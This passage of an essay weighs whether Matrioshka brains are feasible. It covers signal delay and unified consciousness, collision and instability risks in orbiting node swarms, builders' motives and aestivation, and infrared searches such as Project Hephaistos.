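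Bradbury accepted that distant parts would need autonomy, and his paper used space probes to explain why. A controller on Earth waits less than three seconds for a response from the Moon, up to about 45 minutes from Mars and two to three hours from Saturn. Longer waits require a probe to make more decisions on its own. It can still carry out the aims of the people who sent it, so autonomy alone does not make it the kind of separate agent Hughes feared.

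The problem is harder when the parts learn different things. In March 2002 Bradbury wrote that intelligence has to resolve conflicts between experiences that call for entirely different behaviour. A computer of one cubic centimetre can do that quickly, but one that spans the solar system cannot. He suggested a "meta-mind" that lets copies explore different paths and then chooses among them. Until its decision reaches them, however, the copies must rely on their own judgement.

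A year earlier, Bradbury had thought that once minds communicated closely enough to share almost everything they knew, most would never choose to leave the "hive". That may be true of minds near each other, but distant minds could share a great deal and still face long delays. Sandberg liked to quote the network engineer David Clark, who said that money can cure bandwidth problems but that latency is harder because "you can't bribe God".

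Giving every part an exact copy of the same fixed aims would help prevent the drift Hughes described, but the parts could still apply those aims differently as their knowledge diverged. Delay therefore threatens a single agent mainly when its parts think fast and change their views often. Nodes that reconsider their plans once a year could easily stay coordinated across the 300 K shell. Uploads running a million times faster than human brains would experience a century of waiting for each answer from across the shell.

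### One conscious subject

Bradbury's 2002 post also describes scattering every neuron in a human brain through the solar system and connecting them with lasers. He thought the brain should still work if the neurons' internal processes slowed down to match the signal delays. He admitted that nobody knew how much of thought and experience depends on the particular timing of our neurons.

He supposed that one could calculate how far apart the neurons could be before the brain ran slower than normal. John Clark had in effect done this in 1998. Light travels about three million times faster than nerve signals, so it could cross a brain 600 miles wide in the time a nerve signal takes to cross ours. Clark thought we would probably see anything much larger as a colony of closely cooperating individuals, but called this "a matter of taste".

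Bennett (2026), in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, tries to replace taste with a formula. He starts from the common idea that a brain puts together each conscious moment over a short window of time, θ, usually tens to hundreds of milliseconds long. The ingredients of the moment, such as a sound or a feeling, are physical states at different places in the system. Bennett makes two assumptions about them:

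- **Co-instantiation:** at some instant within the window, all the ingredients are present together. It is not enough for each to occur at some point during it.
- **Exchange:** within the same window, the places that carry the ingredients influence one another, with time for a signal to go out and a reply to return.

If no signal travels faster than v, two places that exchange signals directly can be at most vθ/2 apart. A system that needs several such links to join its most distant parts can be correspondingly larger. Its diameter, D, is limited by

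D ≤ κvθ

where κ is half the number of links between the parts that are furthest apart in the network. If everything communicates through a central hub, κ is 1. If every place communicates directly with every other, it is ½. With light-speed signals and a window of 100 milliseconds, the limits are 30,000 km and 15,000 km. The 1,000 K shell is 46 million km across.

Sendall (2025), in *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness*, reaches a similar upper limit of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 km for time windows of 100 to 500 milliseconds. He claims this limit only for theories that tie the unity of consciousness to two-way signalling within a limited time.

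Bennett's formula is less strict than it looks, because κ can be as large as the network allows. If nodes had to exchange signals only with others up to 15,000 km away, a chain of about 3,100 links could span the 1,000 K shell and satisfy the formula with a window of 100 milliseconds, even though no signal could pass between nodes at opposite ends in that time. Sendall avoids this loophole by requiring a round trip between every pair of parts that the unified system needs.

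The evidence does not settle whether either assumption is true. Bennett's simulation counts a moment as unified only if all the required signals return in time, so it cannot show that consciousness needs the signals to return in time. He also reanalyses data on 15 primates, whose brain masses differ by a factor of 148, while the time signals take to travel between the two halves of the brain differs by a factor of only about three. These data show the delays in real brains, but not what would happen to consciousness if the delays were much longer. Bennett says that his limit fails if either assumption is wrong.

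The philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that conscious events have the precise timing that co-instantiation requires. *A metageometric enquiry concerning time, space, and quantum physics* (2008) quotes his 1991 argument that many parts of the brain share the work of cognition and control, so no single moment or place is exactly when or where a conscious event happens. If Dennett is right, a conscious episode can be spread over time and space without all its ingredients being present together at any instant. He was writing about brains a few inches wide, so his view removes one objection to a much larger mind but doesn't show that such a mind could exist.

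Co-instantiation also becomes harder to define at this scale, because Bennett's definition assumes a single objective time. Nodes on the 1,000 K shell orbit at about 76 km a second. According to special relativity, events on opposite sides of the shell that are simultaneous for one node can be nearly 80 milliseconds apart for a node moving in the opposite direction, which is most of a 100-millisecond window.

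Even if both of his assumptions hold, the formula limits a subject's size only for a given window. With a central hub, a subject as large as the 1,000 K shell would need a window of 2.6 minutes, and one as large as the 63 K shell would need 11 hours. *Causal Event Networks* (2014) suggests that the time over which a mind integrates information has no limit in principle, although long processes would be easier to disrupt. *The New Tractatus Program* (2026) agrees that the window depends on the system, but warns that very slow integration may not produce the unified present that ordinary conscious access requires.

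The disagreement is about whether consciousness depends only on the pattern of a process or also on its speed. If only the pattern matters, Bradbury's scattered brain could be conscious, because slowing every part by the same factor would lengthen the time available for integrating signals along with the delays. Its owner would notice only that the outside world had sped up. If consciousness needs integration within some fixed fraction of a second, the scattered brain could behave like its owner without being a single subject. Delay therefore rules out a solar-system-sized subject with a human sense of the present, but as far as anyone knows, a very slow one is possible.

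A builder who wanted a fast conscious mind could keep it small and use the rest of the machine for other work. In October 1998 den Otter proposed this for Jupiter brains, with an "essential self" in a small part of the mass and slower, unconscious programs and backups in the rest. Sandberg estimated that a human-type mind has to fit within a radius of about 300 km and noted that plenty of energy is available within that distance. On the 300 K shell, a patch of that radius receives about 130 terawatts, more than six trillion times the power a human brain uses.

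## Would the orbits hold, and would a superintelligence build it?

A second of human thought would take 45 days on the 63 K shell, so a mind there would need about 270 million years to think as much as a person does in 70 years. The nodes would have to hold their orbits for that long.

Joining the swarm into a solid shell would not help. The shell could not orbit as a swarm does, so its wall would have to support its own weight against the star's gravity. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the stress in a steel wall would be about 3.5 trillion pascals, more than a thousand times what steel can bear. A thicker wall would not reduce the stress, because its weight and strength would increase in the same proportion. The shell would also drift after any nudge, because a star exerts no net pull on a uniform shell around it, so nothing would bring the shell back to the centre. *The Search for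 Technosignatures* (2026) points out that Dyson knew a solid sphere would be unstable.

In May 2002 Sandberg asked the Extropians list what was wrong with "trillions of freely orbiting structures". Amara Graps replied with a 2001 paper by Telemachus Kalvouridis, who had found that light pressure does not upset the orbits of a small particle moving among a ring of larger bodies. His result is reassuring for a single particle, but trillions of nodes can also collide with each other.

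### Would the nodes collide?

The astrophysicist Brian Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculates how long a node in an unguided swarm can expect to last before something hits it:

t(collision) ≈ t(orbit) × (1/2πF) × (d/R) × (v/u)

Here F is the covering fraction, R the shell's radius and d its thickness. The nodes orbit at speed v and typically meet at a relative speed u. In a complete shell F is about 1, and if the orbits are random, u is about equal to v. The table applies the formula to such shells around the Sun, with d equal to R. Making a shell a tenth as thick would cut the time to a tenth.

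| Shell | Orbital speed | One orbit | Expected time to a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 76 km/s | 22 days | 3.5 days |
| 300 K | 23 km/s | 2.3 years | 4 months |
| 63 K | 4.8 km/s | 244 years | 39 years |

A simpler version of the formula in Lacki (2026), in *Dust to Dust*, leaves out the 2π and gives about one orbit. Either way, the swarm fails sooner than the average node's waiting time suggests, because some nodes collide almost at once and each collision can throw out hundreds of fragments fast enough to shatter other nodes. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a node in a complete swarm would collide after about two months, but Lacki's simulations imply that the fragments would grind the swarm down in little more than two days.

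The swarm's own gravity also tends to pull the nodes into clumps, though this danger is slower. Lacki estimates that the instability takes about a thousand orbits to develop in a swarm with a millionth of its star's mass. Bradbury's 10²⁶ kg swarm has about 50 millionths of the Sun's mass, so the instability would take roughly 140 orbits, or about 320 years for the 300 K shell.

A sensible builder would not choose random orbits, but ordering them helps less than one might expect. Any two circular orbits of the same size around a star cross at two points, so each ring of nodes needs its own distance from the star. The rings must also tilt at every angle to catch light going in every direction. Lacki's safest layout nests circular rings of slightly different sizes, each tilted slightly more steeply than the last, so that neighbouring rings move almost together. This leaves most of the shell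 empty and crowds the nodes into the rings. Once the rings begin to overlap, the crowding cancels the benefit of the lower relative speeds, and the collision time is about the same as for random orbits. The layout still provides a delay before the rings overlap and makes collisions gentler at first.

In today's solar system, Jupiter would end that delay. Its gravity slowly stretches any circular orbit tilted more than 39 degrees from Jupiter's into a long ellipse. The ellipse tilts back towards Jupiter's plane, and objects on it cross other orbits at high speed. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, this takes about 150,000 years. Bradbury's plan to dismantle the planets would remove Jupiter, but the swarm's members also disturb one another's orbits. Lacki's formula gives about 45,000 years for this if all 10²⁶ kg orbited at the distance of the 300 K shell.

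Lacki does find a calmer zone between about 0.04 and 0.2 AU, where an effect of general relativity counteracts the pull of the planets. The 1,000 K shell would lie inside it, which favors the small, hot structures Wright argues for. But if a cascade started there, the high orbital speeds would make it especially fast.

### Could the nodes steer?

Bradbury had thought about collisions in February 2000, because he wanted the nodes to orbit "virtually" edge to edge to catch as much light as possible. He considered steering them like solar sails, pushing them with jets or tying them together with diamond cables. He did not know whether nodes full of coolant would be light enough to sail, and he expected solar flares to cause trouble for any that were.

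If all the Sun's light pushed on 10²⁶ kg of nodes, it could change their speed by about 0.4 metres a second each year, whatever the radius of the shell. That would shift a node by up to 48 metres in a day, or 44 km in a month. So a small node with a day's warning could avoid a collision, even though it could use only part of this push to move sideways. Lacki also thinks that starlight may be enough to counter the slow pull of planets if the nodes correct their orbits continuously. He adds that nodes passing close to one another could grapple with tethers and fling each other apart without using propellant. Bradbury's cables could hold a small cluster together, but a net of them around the whole star would bring back the problems of a solid shell.

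Very light nodes would not need to orbit. Lacki mentions a proposal by McInnes (2026) to float them at high latitudes on the pressure of starlight, which would avoid steeply tilted orbits. Around the Sun, such a node could weigh no more than about 0.8 grams per square metre. A 300 K shell made from all of Bradbury's matter would be about 150,000 times too heavy to float. A 10 K shell made from the same matter would be so light that the Sun's radiation would blow it away.

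Jones worked out another layout in 2012. His node is a disc the size of a DVD that weighs about a gram and turns itself by switching patches near its edge between reflecting and absorbing sunlight. A trillion of these discs, a metre apart, form a ring at the Earth's distance from the Sun. A second ring is tilted by about 6 picoradians (trillionths of a radian) and comes very slightly closer to the Sun on one side, so each of its nodes circles a partner in the first ring once a year, always about a metre away. Jones keeps adding rings until a node has about 7,000 neighbours within Bluetooth range, roughly as many as a brain cell has connections. The full bundle has some 500 trillion nodes.

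Neighbouring discs a metre apart in this bundle drift past each other at only about 0.2 micrometres a second, so a collision would do no damage. They would still need constant control, because a disc that sunlight pushed 1 per cent harder than its neighbour could close a one-metre gap in about half an hour. A larger drawback is that the bundle is only about 24 metres thick and catches at most one part in 50 billion of the Sun's light. More rings would catch more, but only steeply tilted rings can catch light that leaves near the Sun's poles, and those cross the others at tens of kilometres a second. Jones answers Lacki well for a ring, but not for a complete shell.

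A working Matrioshka brain could therefore survive as long as its nodes kept steering, and every node has the power and the computer to do so. How long it would survive a general failure depends on the layout. If the orbits cross and the nodes rely on timing to avoid collisions, the builders of a 1,000 K shell might have only days to restore control. Nested rings could give them thousands of years. Lacki imagines self-copying repair machines that gather the debris and turn it into new nodes, although starlight would blow the finest dust away and the machines might evolve to neglect repairs. Without upkeep, he expects most swarms to turn to dust within a few million years. Very cold ones, far from their star, could last much longer.

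### Would the builders want so much computing?

All this upkeep makes sense only for builders who want that much thinking capacity, and Bradbury argued that at least some civilisations would seek as much as they could get. In August 1999, Sandberg suggested that they might turn all their matter into computers that needed less than the star's full output. He had in mind his "Zeus" model, a cold, planet-sized computer made of diamond-like material. Bradbury replied that Sandberg would have to assume builders who did not want to produce as much information as possible, or who threw their memories away, and added that perhaps they were "very enlightened".

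His reply distinguishes storing information, which takes matter but little energy, from producing new information, which takes a continuing supply of energy. Bradbury's own scheme for storing information in circulating light used only a small part of the power budget. If Zeus were the size of the Earth and ran at 77 K, it could radiate only about 10¹⁵ watts, one part in 380 billion of the Sun's output. At the Landauer limit it could erase about a hundred-billionth as many bits per second as the 300 K shell. But a message would cross it in 0.04 seconds instead of 29 minutes, and it would have no swarm to steer. A civilisation that cares most about memory and quick conversation has good reason to prefer Zeus, and Henson's fast uploads would choose something smaller still.

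Bradbury conceded more that December to Jeff Davis, who had asked whether superintelligences would settle on the best compromise between speed and depth of thought, after which their use of resources would level off. Bradbury found this hard to predict. He guessed that surviving takes less complex thought than dealing with one's peers, and that a solitary superintelligence might not need peers if it could find enough to think about. It could also suspend itself for long periods, using energy only to repair damage from cosmic rays and similar hazards. Once it could simulate variants of itself, it might have no reason to reproduce.

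These concessions leave competition as one of the main reasons to keep growing. A superintelligence with rivals may need to keep up with them, while one without rivals can stop growing whenever it likes. Suspension also suits Bradbury's design poorly, because a swarm has to steer even when nobody in it is thinking. But none of this shows that every superintelligence would refuse to build a Matrioshka brain. Zeus suits some goals and not others, and Bradbury needed only some builders with a use for a star's full power.

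### Would it be better to wait?

A civilisation could want as much computation as possible and still leave its star alone for now. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose that advanced civilisations may be aestivating, or sleeping through a hot season. The Landauer limit falls with temperature, and the expansion of the universe is cooling the cosmic microwave background. In about 1.4 trillion years, the background will reach a floor of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, set by the faint radiation of the cosmic horizon. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. By this calculation, the energy in the Earth's mass could eventually power more computation than the energy in the whole observable universe could now.

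The wait need not feel long to minds that can pause themselves. But the plan requires a civilisation that cares about the very distant future, can defend its territory and can stop its own members from using the energy early. The civilisation would also have a reason to wake up once the temperature reaches its floor, because it would gain nothing by waiting longer.

Robin Hanson and the physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel rejected the calculation in a published comment in 2019. They argued that it wrongly assumes a computer can shed entropy only into the cosmic background. Today's universe is full of matter far from its maximum entropy, which can absorb the computer's entropy instead. A civilisation that uses this matter gains nothing by waiting for the universe to cool, for the reason Hanson had given on the Extropians list in 1997. Sandberg and colleagues had accepted that erasure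 could use an ordered reservoir instead of energy, but they thought that making one would presumably take work unless it occurred naturally, and Bennett, Riedel and Hanson replied in effect that such reservoirs do occur naturally.

Their reply removes the promised factor of 10³⁰ as a general reason to wait. A builder also has some reason to hurry, because stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light. A civilisation that wanted to save its fuel would first have to put out its star or take it apart. If it did neither, a Matrioshka brain would at least use energy that would otherwise be lost.

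### What have searches found?

Bradbury thought that some of these machines might already exist. Galaxies contain much more mass than astronomers can see, and part of this dark matter could be ordinary matter that gives off little light. Astronomers searched for such objects by microlensing, and in 1995 they estimated that the objects made up about 19 per cent of the dark matter around the Milky Way, according to APS News' *MACHO Project Makes First Detection of Dark Matter in Milky Way* (1995). In July 2000, Bradbury proposed Matrioshka brains as the missing ordinary matter. He usually granted that the galaxy also seems to need more exotic dark matter, which Matrioshka brains would not explain.

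Davis objected that so many brains would fill space with infrared light. Infrared photons destroy very energetic gamma rays by turning them into pairs of electrons and positrons, yet such gamma rays reach the Earth from other galaxies. Bradbury answered that this limit on infrared light covered only photons of 0.03 to 3 electronvolts, and that shells colder than liquid nitrogen would radiate below that range. He was only partly right, because a shell at 77 K emits about 30 per cent of its power above 0.03 electronvolts, and one at 63 K about 18 per cent. At 24 K, which Bradbury associated with liquid neon in a post from 2002, the share falls to about 0.03 per cent.

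In the same post, Bradbury estimated that a single layer of magnesium oxide radiators at 63 K would need twice the mass of all the planets. Radiators of the same thickness at 24 K would need nearly fifty times as much. He pictured brains "leaving snail trails" through giant gas clouds as they collected the material. He hoped that Matrioshka brains could help account for the missing mass, but BBC Science Focus' *Black holes and the multiverse could account for all dark matter* reports that later studies found compact dark objects make up only a tiny fraction of it. That leaves little for Matrioshka brains to explain, whether or not the astrophysicists were right to refuse to discuss them.

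Infrared searches test the idea more directly, because a swarm turns starlight into heat. Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University, examined about five million stars and in 2024 picked out seven red dwarfs with unexplained excess infrared light, amounting to between 7 and 17 per cent of each star's output. The James Webb Space Telescope later observed two of them. In both cases, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found a dusty galaxy far behind the star and almost in line with it. The images showed a separate source about an arcsecond from each star, whereas a swarm at the suspected temperature would look more than ten times smaller than the finest detail the telescope could resolve.

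The other candidates now look doubtful too. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the seven stars and three similar ones are ordinary red dwarfs, but could not yet explain the infrared light from most of them. For a majority of the original seven, the infrared light comes from a point slightly to one side of the star, which suggests a background galaxy. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) describes this offset as the best test available until sharper images exist. *An unresolved extreme warm infrared excess toward a nearby low-mass star* (2026) describes a new case that could also be dust or a hidden background source.

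*Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) calculates that if all seven candidates are false, at most about one star in 1.5 million now has a detectable swarm. Searches of whole galaxies have also found nothing convincing. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) conclude in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* that at most about one nearby galaxy in 6,200 turns starlight equal to a fifth or more of the Milky Way's output into heat at about 300 K.

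Hephaistos could easily have missed a finished Matrioshka brain, however. It began with stars that the Gaia telescope had seen in visible light, and a complete brain would hide its star. Most of the heat from a 63 K outer shell would also lie at longer wavelengths than the search used. *Slysh haloes* (2026) similarly argues that efficient computers might use only a small part of their star's light and release heat so cold that submillimetre telescopes would have a better chance of finding it. That applies if the builders mainly want to make their energy last. If they are short of matter, their machines would be warmer and easier to see in the infrared.

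We would learn little about what superintelligences want from even a perfect search. The number of swarms visible today depends on how many civilisations arise, how many of them can build one, how many choose to, and how long the swarms last. If each swarm lasted less than about 6,700 years, every star could have had one at some time in the past ten billion years without exceeding the limit of one star in 1.5 million. If swarms last for billions of years, that limit means they are very rare, but that could be because there is almost nobody to build them.
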